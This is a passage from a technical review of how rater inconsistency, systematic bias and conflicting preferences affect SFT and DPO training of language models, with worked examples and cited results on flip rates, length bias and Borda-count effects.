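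If one AI model writes the demonstrations and a related model judges the results, a comparison with DPO can favour SFT more than it would with an unrelated judge. *SP^2DPO* (2026) used different models for labelling and judging as a precaution, although unrelated models can still share biases.

AI raters also differ from one another. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) built a labelling system that combines predicted human preferences with checks of correctness, and used its labels to train an SFT version of Zephyr-7B with DPO. The resulting models did consistently better than models trained on the original UltraFeedback dataset, which GPT-4 had helped to construct. This was true even though one version of the labelling system ran on two open models much smaller than GPT-4. Many of the tests covered factual questions or explicit instructions, where a rater that checks correctness has an advantage,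 so the results are weak evidence about which rater is better on matters of taste.

Strong AI judges were a poor substitute for people when comparing ways to place advertisements in chatbot answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human comparisons of these placements, then tested how well AI judges could predict people's choices. Before training, Qwen3-8B was the weakest judge. After DPO on the human comparisons, it did significantly better than frontier models that were only prompted. The gain was larger when the advertisement was not labelled, so the judge had to work out how the placement would affect a reader. The experiment trained a judge rather than a model that writes answers, but it suggests that people's preferences contained information that the frontier models could not supply.

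### Answering for the wrong community

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model writes for the wrong audience. They collected about 1.4 million preference pairs from 187 Reddit communities. In each pair, the chosen comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the rejected one, even though it appeared later. For each of five subject areas, they trained a Llama 2 7B model with SFT and then DPO, putting the community's name before each question.

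After training, the team replaced the correct community's name with that of a random community from the same subject area. They gave GPT-4 the correct name and had it predict which answer would get more upvotes in that community. The table shows how often answers written for a random community beat those written for the correct one. For comparison, the last column gives the win rate of a DPO model that was given no community names.

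| Subject | Random community against correct community | No community against correct community |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47.8% | 43.3% |
| Science | 44.2% | 44.4% |
| History | 43.8% | 37.7% |
| Politics | 41.2% | 40.3% |
| Gender and sexuality | 46.1% | 45.0% |

Answers for the random community lost in every subject. The loss was largest in politics, where communities differ most obviously in their values, and smallest in finance. Kumar and colleagues conclude that giving people answers meant for someone else makes their experience worse.

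That holds only in comparison with answers meant for the right community. Compared with those answers, the wrong name did about as well as no name in science and slightly better in the other four subjects. The two columns come from separate comparisons, and nobody compared a wrong name with no name directly. On these figures, using the wrong name mostly removes the benefit of personalisation and doesn't make the answers worse than generic ones.

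In the same experiment, adding the community's name made little difference with SFT alone. The model with names won between 49.6% and 55.2% of comparisons against the model without them. With DPO, it won between 55.0% and 62.3%. This is probably because many of the comments a community liked would have been popular elsewhere too, so the rejected comments show its particular tastes more clearly. If the same is true of individuals, the choice of rater should matter more for DPO than for SFT.

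GPT-4 was only predicting what each community would like. Kumar and colleagues could not recruit enough community members to judge the answers, so they used similar people instead, such as women who use Reddit in place of members of the AskWomen community. Across eight communities, these judges preferred the DPO model with names in 46.5% of comparisons and the one without in 37.1%. Their majority verdicts matched GPT-4's 69.8% of the time. The judges did not compare answers for the right community with answers for the wrong one, so the result of that comparison depends on GPT-4 alone.

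The wrong-community test changed only the name in the prompt, using one model trained on the preferences of every community in a subject area. A model trained on a single person's preferences would have learned nothing about anyone else's, so its losses with other people could be larger.

### Clinicians against automatic scores

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* that the choice of judge can change which training method appears best. They used 8,201 patient records from a Chinese hospital to train an 8-billion-parameter medical model to recommend infertility treatment and explain its reasoning. After SFT, they trained separate copies further with DPO and GRPO. The GRPO reward depended only on whether the final decisions matched the records, not on the reasoning.

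| Measure | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on three decisions | 76.7% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Initial diagnosis at least partly right | 87.5% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| Clinicians' choice of best response | 51.2% | not tested | 26.2% |
| Responses with unsupported content | 18.5% | not tested | 15.0% |

GRPO had the best automatic scores, followed by SFT and then DPO. The three methods differed very little in average accuracy, but DPO did noticeably worse on the initial diagnosis. A second training pass over the same pairs made DPO worse still, cutting its accuracy on the choice of treatment from 75.0% to 12%.

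Two reproductive medicine specialists from the research team then reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had written which response. They chose between the SFT response, the GRPO response and the treatment plan in the patient's record. They chose the recorded plan 22.6% of the time and favoured SFT over GRPO, the reverse of the automatic ranking. They didn't see DPO's responses, so the study can't show whether they would have preferred DPO to SFT.

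The clinicians seem to have valued something that the automatic scores did not measure. Their feasibility ratings for treatment plans barely depended on whether the drug dose matched the record. The SFT model's plans averaged 4.23 out of 5 when the dose matched and 4.19 when it did not. Liu and colleagues think that the clinicians judged each plan as a whole, and that GRPO did not reward the model for preserving good reasoning. Presentation may also have affected the ratings, since the clinicians preferred the SFT model's fuller responses to physicians' actual treatment plans.

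Liu and colleagues call these findings exploratory, and the disagreement between their two clinicians supports that caution. One preferred SFT to GRPO in 77.5% of cases and the other in only 54%, which in about 100 cases is consistent with no preference. Their individual ratings were usually within one point of each other, but nearly all were 3, 4 or 5, so they would often have been close by chance. After correction for chance, agreement on the ratings was only 0.05. If the team had asked only the first clinician, they would have found a clear preference for SFT, but not if they had asked only the second.

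## How random inconsistency weakens the gain

Two raters may disagree because their tastes differ, or because one of them skimmed a long answer or clicked the wrong button and recorded a verdict they would not stand by. The simplest model treats these mistakes as random and gives every verdict the same probability of being the opposite of the rater's settled preference, whichever pair of answers is being compared. This probability is the flip rate, ε.

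### What flips do to the target

Suppose a rater who judged carefully would prefer A with probability p. The record can show A for two reasons. Either the rater prefers A and records it correctly, or the rater prefers B and the verdict flips. The observed preference rate is therefore

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

For the 90% rater in the earlier two-answer example, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers the observed rate to 74%. The ideal DPO margin, which is the log odds of that rate, falls from 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. It is still positive and would change sign only if more than half the verdicts were flipped. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same formula and tests it by training on one simulated pair with a fixed correct answer. The learned preference probability settled at about 1 − ε, where ε is the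 flip rate.

The table extends the two-answer example to other flip rates. The win rates are calculated for a rater who judges carefully when comparing the trained model with the reference model.

| Flip rate | Verdicts for A | Ideal DPO margin | Win rate after SFT on chosen answers | Win rate after DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 | 66% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.52 | 63% | 70% |
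| 0.2 | 74% | 1.05 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 0.66 | 56% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 0.32 | 53% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The lead over 50% after SFT shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2ε, while DPO loses almost nothing until the verdicts are nearly random. On these figures, random errors are a much bigger problem for SFT than for DPO. But the figures unrealistically assume unlimited verdicts on the same pair and training that runs to the minimum of the loss.

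### From self-agreement to a flip rate

Nobody can observe a flip directly, but repeated judgements give an estimate. If the rater's settled preference on a pair stays the same and errors on the two occasions are independent, the verdicts match when both are right or both are wrong. Self-agreement a is then

a = (1 − ε)² + ε², which gives ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Self-agreement of 80%, like Maria's in the earlier example, implies a flip rate of about 0.11. The flip rate is a little over half the 20% mismatch rate because each mismatch contains one wrong verdict and one right one.

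The ten participants who repeated their judgements for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves 68% of the time, which implies a flip rate of about 0.20. The 95% interval for agreement is about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to flip rates from 0.31 down to 0.12, and it would be wider if it allowed for the small number of people. Some of the 24 mismatches may not have been reversals, because an answer of "about the same" on the second occasion also counted as a mismatch.

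The conversion fails if the errors aren't independent. A rater who remembers the first verdict may repeat it, which makes the estimated flip rate too low. The formula gives a flip rate of zero for a rater who always picks the longer answer.

Uneven errors also distort the estimate. If a rater never errs on half the pairs and errs 40% of the time on the other half, the average flip rate is 0.2, but self-agreement is 76%, which the formula converts to 0.14. The formula can also overestimate the flip rate by counting real variation as error. The 90% rater's self-agreement of 82% converts to a flip rate of 0.1, even if every choice of B was deliberate.

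Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some verdicts have no settled preference behind them. In the PRISM dataset, they found 44 cases where a person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as having no real preference behind them, and 14 as preferences that people formed on the spot. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. If a rater has no preference between two greetings, the recorded verdict can't be a flipped preference, but DPO will still treat it as a real one.

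They also argue that inconsistent raters' errors lean in one direction. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were, and the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Part of this difference could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if errors do lean in one direction, collecting more verdicts won't cancel them out.

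### How often people agree

Agreement between raters is easier to measure than self-agreement, and it is often low even among experts. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) had nine physicians score 150 model-written notes on nine qualities, including accuracy and organisation. Depending on the pair, two physicians favoured the same model's note 62% to 74% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.326. The physicians worked from written instructions and used a version of an established questionnaire, so a vague task is unlikely to explain the low agreement.

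If the nine physicians had the same settled preferences and disagreed only because of independent errors, these figures would imply flip rates of about 0.15 to 0.26. The true rates are probably lower, because some of the disagreement must come from different views about what makes a good note.

Researchers often claim that people judge more reliably when choosing between two answers than when scoring each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 pairs of answers with 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. The annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two answers or declared a tie. Two annotators judged each pair. In the table, kappa is another measure of agreement corrected for chance.

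| Comparison | Same verdict | Same verdict or at least one tie | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, using scores | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |
| Two annotators, using choices | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| One annotator's scores and choices | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |

Choices were hardly more reliable than scores. An annotator's own scores and choices agreed only 60% of the time, about as often as two different annotators made the same choice. Outright contradictions were less common within one person (12%) than between two people making choices (19%). This isn't a true measure of self-agreement, because the question changed between the two occasions. But it does suggest that how a developer asks for a preference affects the answer, even when the rater and the pair stay the same.

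Such figures depend heavily on how ties are treated. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research ideas, human annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time but contradicted each other only 10% of the time. Many people have no strong preference between two reasonable answers. Ordinary DPO cannot use a tie, so a developer must either drop the pair or make the rater choose. A forced choice between equally good answers is close to random, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from any other preference.

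Raters can disagree with one another even when each is fairly consistent. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. However, they were rating similarity rather than preference, and a one-point change could still reverse a close choice.

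### When each pair gets one chance

With one verdict per pair, DPO can fit a flipped label as firmly as a correct one, and the flipped label can even have a larger effect on training. Suppose the model has learned a rater's general preference and has a margin of 2 in the right direction on a set of similar pairs. The factor σ(−m), which scales the training step, is then 0.12 for a correctly labelled pair and 0.88 for a flipped one, about seven times as large.

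If there is one flipped pair for every four correct ones, then at a margin of 2 the flipped pair's push of 0.88 outweighs the correct pairs' combined 0.48. The margin for the general preference therefore falls until the pushes balance at log 4, or 1.39. After that, the main way to reduce the loss further is to learn the pairs individually, including the flipped ones. Wang and colleagues give the larger push from flipped pairs as a reason why DPO tends to overfit wrong labels.

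Results in *ROPO* (2024) fit this account. With 20% or 40% of the labels altered, DPO models were generally worse after a second or third pass through a summarisation dataset than after the first. Memorised errors are a likely cause, but DPO can also lose quality late in training for other reasons.

When a pair is flipped, SFT on chosen answers copies the answer that the rater actually liked less, with the same multiplier as for any other answer. The harm depends on how bad that answer is. If the model being trained wrote both answers, copying the wrong one should leave it roughly where it started. DPO would also make the better answer less likely, so a single flipped pair probably does more damage under DPO, even though DPO is more tolerant in the ideal calculation.

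There seems to be no direct test of how DPO and SFT compare when trained on the same flipped labels, because experiments that flip labels rarely retrain the SFT model on the flipped choices. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports win rates for both methods against PaLM 2-L, a Google model. DPO's win rate fell from 83.0% when 10% of labels were flipped to 79.6% when 30% were. SFT's win rate was 47.7% at every flip rate, which implies that the SFT model was not trained on the flipped labels. DPO kept a large lead over SFT, but the results don't show how SFT would have performed with the same errors in its training data.

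### How many more comparisons errors cost

Flips shrink the lead of a preference over 50% by a factor of 1 − 2ε. For a weak preference, the number of comparisons needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of that factor:

1 / (1 − 2ε)².

At a flip rate of 0.2, a rater needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons as one who makes no errors. In the earlier example, a friendlier tone raised an answer's chance of winning to 60%, and detecting the effect took about 200 comparisons. With a fifth of the verdicts flipped, that chance falls to 56% and the number of comparisons needed rises to about 540. 400 comparisons from this rater provide about as much information as 144 without errors. At a flip rate of 0.4, the rater would need 25 times as many comparisons as one who makes no errors.

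Im and Li (2025) derive the same factor in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, which presents a theory of how DPO performs on new examples. They assume two groups of prompts, each with its own correct one-token answer, and represent each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. They flip each label with probability ε and calculate how often the trained model has a positive margin for the correct answer on a new prompt.

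If each group clusters tightly and the groups are far apart, errors on new prompts stay close to zero for flip rates up to

1/2 − C × √(log N / N),

where N is the number of training examples and C depends on how tightly the groups cluster. Going from 200 examples to 2,000 shrinks the gap below one half by a factor of about 2.6. When the groups are looser or closer together, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². At a flip rate of one half, the model is right half the time on average.

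This result is more optimistic than the account of memorised errors, but the two are compatible. Im and Li's proof covers training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, before the model has had much chance to learn individual pairs. Their result therefore supports stopping early when labels are unreliable, but it doesn't show that DPO remains safe if training continues.

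They also ran simulations with 200, 600 and 2,000 examples, amounts that one person could supply. As predicted, with more examples, the flip rate could rise further before accuracy fell. With few examples and poorly separated groups, even moderate flip rates reduced accuracy.

Tests on Llama models followed a similar pattern. Im and Li trained the models to give the preferred response to statements about particular behaviours, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Flipped labels did less harm when a model's internal representations of the two groups of statements were further apart. On the harder of two behaviours, this distance was 7.2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 5.1 for its base version and 3.3 for a smaller base model. The first was the most robust to flips and the last was the least. A model that already follows instructions may therefore be a better starting point for someone whose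 verdicts are inconsistent, though this experiment tested simple responses to statements, not the quality of full written answers.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Most evidence about how errors in preference labels affect DPO comes from experiments that swap the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of a public dataset's pairs, then train as usual. An early example, *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), modelled errors as random flips at a known rate and found that DPO performed significantly worse when the rate was high.

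Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found that added noise does more harm when the noise rate is already high. At noise rates below 0.3, another ten percentage points of noise reduced performance by less than ten points. Above 0.4, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. The trained models still won more than half of comparisons at a rate of 0.45, but fewer than half at 0.5, so completely random preferences made the models worse. Devanathan and colleagues, by contrast, found that their DPO model's score rose after they randomised the labels. The effect of random labels probably depends on the model and the test.

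Wang and colleagues provide more recent figures for two small models and two datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries. They trained each model with SFT on preferred answers, then with DPO, and used GPT-5 to compare the result with the SFT model. The last column shows how much of the DPO model's original lead over a 50% win rate remained when they flipped 40% of the labels.

| Model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Share of lead left at 40% |
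|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, conversations | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% | 27% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, conversations | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% | 32% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% | 19% |

DPO still beat the SFT model in every case, and the second 20% of flips always reduced its lead more than the first. But DPO training was much less robust to flipped labels here than in the ideal two-answer example, where flipping 40% of the labels left more than nine-tenths of the lead. In the worst case here, only about 20% of the lead remained, which is what one would expect if the lead shrank in proportion to 1 − 2ε.

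This is the closest available comparison of DPO with SFT on chosen answers when labels are unreliable, but it may be unfair to DPO. If the SFT model was trained on the unflipped labels, it had better data than the DPO stage that followed. The figures are best read as a measure of what DPO adds to a good SFT model when only the preference pairs contain the extra errors.

The data behind the "no added flips" column also contain errors. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in the conversation dataset are wrong. If a quarter were wrong at the start and errors were independent, flipping 40% at random would bring the total to 45% (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4). On that assumption, it is impressive that DPO still won 69.8% of comparisons, and this probably depended on a large dataset in which most errors could cancel out.

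Other experiments found losses of very different sizes. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), flipping 40% of labels reduced DPO's win rate only from 84.5% to 79.6% on the conversation dataset and from 60.3% to 55.5% on UltraFeedback. These are averages over ten runs with standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the declines. *ROPO* reports that flipping 20% of labels reduced DPO's win rate by as much as 14.4%.

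*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) reports a drop of 8.7% at the same flip rate on an automatic conversation test. The paper uses β inconsistently in its formulas, so this figure deserves less weight. Random flips weakened DPO in all these experiments, but the results don't show how large a loss to expect with a new model and dataset.

The loss may also differ on other measures. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) measured how often models preferred the right answer in a pair. With a version of DPO designed for uncertain labels, that rate fell from 63.5% to 55.3% when 40% of the labels were wrong.

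None of these experiments used one person's preferences, and their datasets were much larger than one person could label. With thousands of similar pairs, the correct verdicts can outweigh the flipped ones. With 300 pairs covering many subjects, a particular preference may appear in only ten of them. Three flips would make the split seven to three, and four would make it six to four, which is hard to tell from indifference. The same flip rate would therefore probably do more harm to a model trained on one rater's small dataset.

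### Human errors are not spread evenly

Artificial flips are equally likely on every pair, so they often mark a terrible answer as the better one, which people rarely do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called an answer "much better" made the same choice three days later in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". These rates convert to flip rates of about 0.15 and 0.29. With so few comparisons, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six, but it is in the direction the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

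Reading behaviour also links errors to close choices. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators moved between the two answers. Those who went back and forth at least twice, which seems to be a sign of indecision, disagreed with other annotators more often. Those who reread the text, which seems to be a sign of care, agreed with others more often.

However, a pair that is close for one rater or question may not be close for another. Dsouza and Kovatchev found little overlap between the pairs annotators disagreed on when scoring answers and those they disagreed on when choosing between them. A developer may therefore struggle to predict which pairs a rater will misjudge.

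Im and Li tested both patterns of error, one where every label had the same chance of flipping and one where the chance was higher when the two answers were closer in quality. Accuracy fell in a similar way under both, which suggests that results from artificial flips are still a useful guide to overall performance.

An overall score can hide what the model fails to learn, though. Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs, half with an obvious winner and half close, and makes 20 errors. If the errors are spread evenly, the flip rate is 0.2 throughout, and the rater needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons of each kind to make up for them. If all 20 errors fall on the close pairs, the flip rate is zero on the obvious pairs and 0.4 on the close ones. The model can then learn to avoid plainly bad answers as easily as if the rater had made no mistakes, but the rater would need about 1,250 close comparisons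 to teach it the finer preferences as well as 50 error-free ones would.

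## How systematic error and conflicting raters reverse the gain

Random flips shrink the gain from training, but they reverse it only if more than half of the verdicts are wrong, which is unlikely to happen by chance. A reversal requires systematic errors, so that on some class of prompts more than half of the recorded verdicts favour the answer the developer did not want.

In the two-answer example, suppose a careful rater would prefer A 90% of the time, but the recorded verdicts favour A only 45% of the time. SFT on chosen answers then gives A a probability of 0.45. DPO at β = 0.1 raises A's odds of 45/55 to the tenth power, giving A a probability of about 0.12. In the table, the careful rater compares each trained model with the reference model, which gives A and B equally often.

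| Recorded verdicts for A | Probability of A after SFT | Probability of A after DPO | Win rate after SFT | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 52% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 45% | 12% | 48% | 35% |
| 40% | 40% | 2% | 46% | 31% |

When the share of verdicts for A drops from 55% to 45%, the win rate falls by 4 points after SFT and by about 30 points after DPO. DPO with a small β tolerates random errors because it turns a slight majority into near-certainty, but it does the same when that majority is wrong. The calculation again assumes unlimited verdicts and complete training, so a real model would usually move in the same direction but by less.

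A rater who is usually right can still make the model worse on one class of prompts. Suppose the better answer is the longer one on 80% of prompts, and the rater picks it 90% of the time there. On the other 20%, the better answer is the shorter one, and the rater picks it only 40% of the time. The rater then picks the better answer 80% of the time overall, but training still pushes the model toward the worse answer on a fifth of the prompts.

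### A bias towards something visible

*BA-DPO* describes this kind of rater by adding one number to the Bradley–Terry model. The rater judges each answer by its quality, plus a bias θ if the answer has some visible feature, such as greater length. If the better answer lacks the feature and the worse one has it, the better answer wins with probability

σ(d − θ),

where d is the difference in quality. The verdicts reverse whenever θ is larger than d.

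Real biases can be large enough for this. *BA-DPO* used MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 identified annotators judged 10,461 pairs. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the verdicts. Some of those wins were presumably deserved, and the method estimated the bias at between 0.7 and 0.8. With a bias of 0.8, a short answer that would otherwise win 90% of verdicts wins 80%, and one that would otherwise win 60% wins only 40%. The bias therefore weakens clear preferences and reverses slight ones, which is another risk in asking a rater to judge mainly close pairs, even though those pairs are the most informative in theory.

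*BA-DPO* tested what DPO does with a bias that raters share by planting one. It ended each answer in a public dataset with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters, in three groups of 20, voted on pairs of answers. All three groups leaned towards names suggesting a woman. Two groups leaned towards names suggesting a Black person, and the third leaned the other way. The starting model used each kind of name about equally often.

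After DPO, the probability of a woman's name was 0.96 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.97 in one with 8 billion. The probability of a name that suggested a Black person was 0.99 in both. But when two answers differed only in the race suggested by the name, the favoured name had won only about 67% of the votes. By the rule in the two-answer example, SFT on the same verdicts would have given the favoured name a probability of about 0.67, whereas DPO almost eliminated the names that won the other third of the votes.

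With the signatures removed, a reward model scored both DPO models' answers higher than those of the starting models, so a developer who looked only at overall quality would have thought the training had succeeded.

Every run began from the same balanced SFT model, so these experiments show what DPO adds with real raters but don't compare it with SFT. On MultiPref, DPO lengthened the smaller model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens and the larger model's from 310 to 378. The annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, but DPO increased its frequency by less than the variation between runs. When the models ranked unseen pairs, they predicted the annotators' choices about seven percentage points more accurately if the two answers differed in formatting. The models had therefore learned the formatting bias too, but it barely affected the answers they wrote.

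### SFT and DPO on data with shortcuts

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on data with misleading patterns. For example, they built pairs in which the chosen answer contained an irrelevant date and the rejected answer did not, so a model could learn to add dates instead of learning to answer correctly. They also tested KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

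They put such patterns into either 10% or 90% of the training data and tested the models on a wider range of questions. Each cell below gives accuracy at 10%, then at 90%, averaged over Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In two more tasks, which asked models to follow unusual writing instructions, most scores were close to zero.

| Task and misleading pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
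| Questions about a passage, irrelevant keyword | 46.6%, 46.9% | 30.5%, 30.7% | 31.1%, 30.6% |
| Questions about a passage, irrelevant date | 39.9%, 42.3% | 31.1%, 30.2% | 30.4%, 31.7% |
| Questions about a passage, answer never in the first 30% of it | 43.9%, 32.0% | 30.5%, 30.1% | 30.2%, 29.0% |
| Questions about a passage, chosen answer always "no answer" | 46.5%, 10.8% | 30.9%, 28.4% | 30.7%, 20.0% |
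| Maths, irrelevant keyword | 55.1%, 56.7% | 77.5%, 78.1% | 80.2%, 80.7% |
| Maths, correct answer always from 1 to 5 | 53.8%, 64.3% | 78.7%, 77.9% | 80.0%, 75.1% |
| Writing, only three words in the constraints | 38.5%, 32.9% | 40.1%, 37.1% | 38.4%, 39.9% |

The "no answer" data come closest to a reversal. When they made up 90% of the training data, SFT accuracy fell by more than three-quarters, while DPO accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. This seems to contradict the two-answer example, in which SFT is safer when verdicts tend to favour the wrong answer.

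The training settings may explain the difference. SFT made three passes through the data and DPO made one, and SFT's learning rate was nearly seven times as high. DPO's average stayed between 77.5% and 78.7% in maths, and between 28.4% and 31.1% on the passages, whichever dataset it used. The simplest explanation is that DPO barely changed the models. Without scores for the untrained models, we can't confirm this or tell which datasets made a model worse than before training.

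Shuieh and colleagues suggest instead that comparing pairs helps a model separate correct from incorrect reasoning, and that SFT is more vulnerable to shortcuts in maths. But SFT's maths scores rose when the misleading pattern became more common, so their results give little support to the second claim. The chosen answers that contained irrelevant keywords and dates were still correct, so those tests measure how easily a pattern distracts a model, which is a milder problem than verdicts that favour the wrong answer.

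### Inconsistent raters who lean one way

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistent raters' errors lean in one direction. They base this claim on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

The researchers could not measure self-agreement directly, because nobody had rated the same prompt twice. Instead, they had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. When a person had rated at least five prompts in a theme, the researchers divided the variance of those ratings by the variance expected from the same number of ratings drawn at random from everything that person had rated. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within the theme as across all the prompts they rated. A lower ratio counts as more consistent.

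People with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65). The 13-point gap mentioned earlier is between the higher-ratio and lower-ratio halves. To see whether this would change a dataset's labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm exceeded 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

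That figure may be too high. In the detailed results, 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The two counts add up to 28, which is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine both tests. If so, keeping only the more consistent raters changed about 11% of the labels.

The ratio also may not measure reliability. Suppose one person rates a mild question about privacy at 20 and a request for help with stalking at 90, while another rates both at 90. The first person's ratings vary more within the theme, but that person may give exactly the same ratings next week. The second may just be stricter. Dividing by each person's own variance corrects for people who use only part of the scale, but not for this difference in standards. Some of the correlation could therefore reflect different standards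 among raters who are all reliable.

Ghafouri and colleagues have better evidence from prompts that make the same request in different words. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app received average ratings of 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of people changed their own rating by more than 30 points. The changes almost cancelled out. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of people changed their rating by that much, but the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Individual inconsistency was about equally common in the two cases, but only the reactor wording moved people mainly in one direction. (One researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and some people may reasonably have thought the first reactor request more reckless.)

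No one trained a model on these ratings, so their effect on DPO or SFT is an inference. A developer could turn them into preference pairs by choosing a refusal when the majority calls a request harmful and a helpful answer otherwise. Each changed label would then swap the chosen and rejected answers. A lean of 13 points wouldn't affect plainly dangerous requests, but it could reverse the training on borderline ones. If the only rater is unusually lenient, no stricter rater can offset the error.

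### Pooling raters with opposed tastes

Most verdicts can also favour the response with the lower average reward, even when every rater is careful. Suppose 60% of raters favour response A by 2 units of reward and the other 40% favour response B by 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater in the majority picks A 88% of the time, while one in the minority picks B almost every time. A therefore wins about 53% of the verdicts (0.6 × 0.88), although B's average reward is 2.8 units higher (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2).

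SFT on the pooled verdicts gives A a probability of 53%, and DPO at β = 0.1 gives it 76%. A model trained to maximise average reward with the same β would almost always answer B. The reversal occurs because a verdict records which answer won but not by how much. Beyond a difference of about 5 units, a stronger preference hardly changes how often an answer wins.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this as a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the verdicts but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's identity. It connects ordinary preference learning to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it would win against the other answers in the data, averaged over all the raters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues,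 2025) adapts this result to DPO, where, with enough data, the answers with the highest Borda counts gain the most probability relative to the reference model.

This order matches the rewards of a single rater whose tastes don't change, but it may not match the average reward across several raters. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of rater who judge summaries.

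| Rater | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, so DPO favours them. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". But medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons with either of the others. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that favours none of the three, DPO would produce a model that writes medium summaries 36% of the time and each of the others 32%. If training maximised average reward instead, the model would write medium summaries only about 2% of the time. Here DPO mostly fails to learn what the raters care about, and it favours the worst option only slightly.

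The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer includes. In another example, two equally large groups have opposite favourites, and a third answer is everyone's second choice. The second group's favourite has the highest average reward. DPO ranks it first when the third answer makes up 2% of the answers in the comparisons, but ranks the first group's favourite above it when the third answer makes up 4%. Collecting more verdicts on the same mix of answers would not correct the ranking.

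To check that such cases were not contrived, Shirali and colleagues applied the same calculation to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often the options appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. These results suggest that the problem is fairly common when people's views differ, although most rankings were stable. The calculations used survey answers and did not test trained models.

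### What anonymous verdicts cannot reveal

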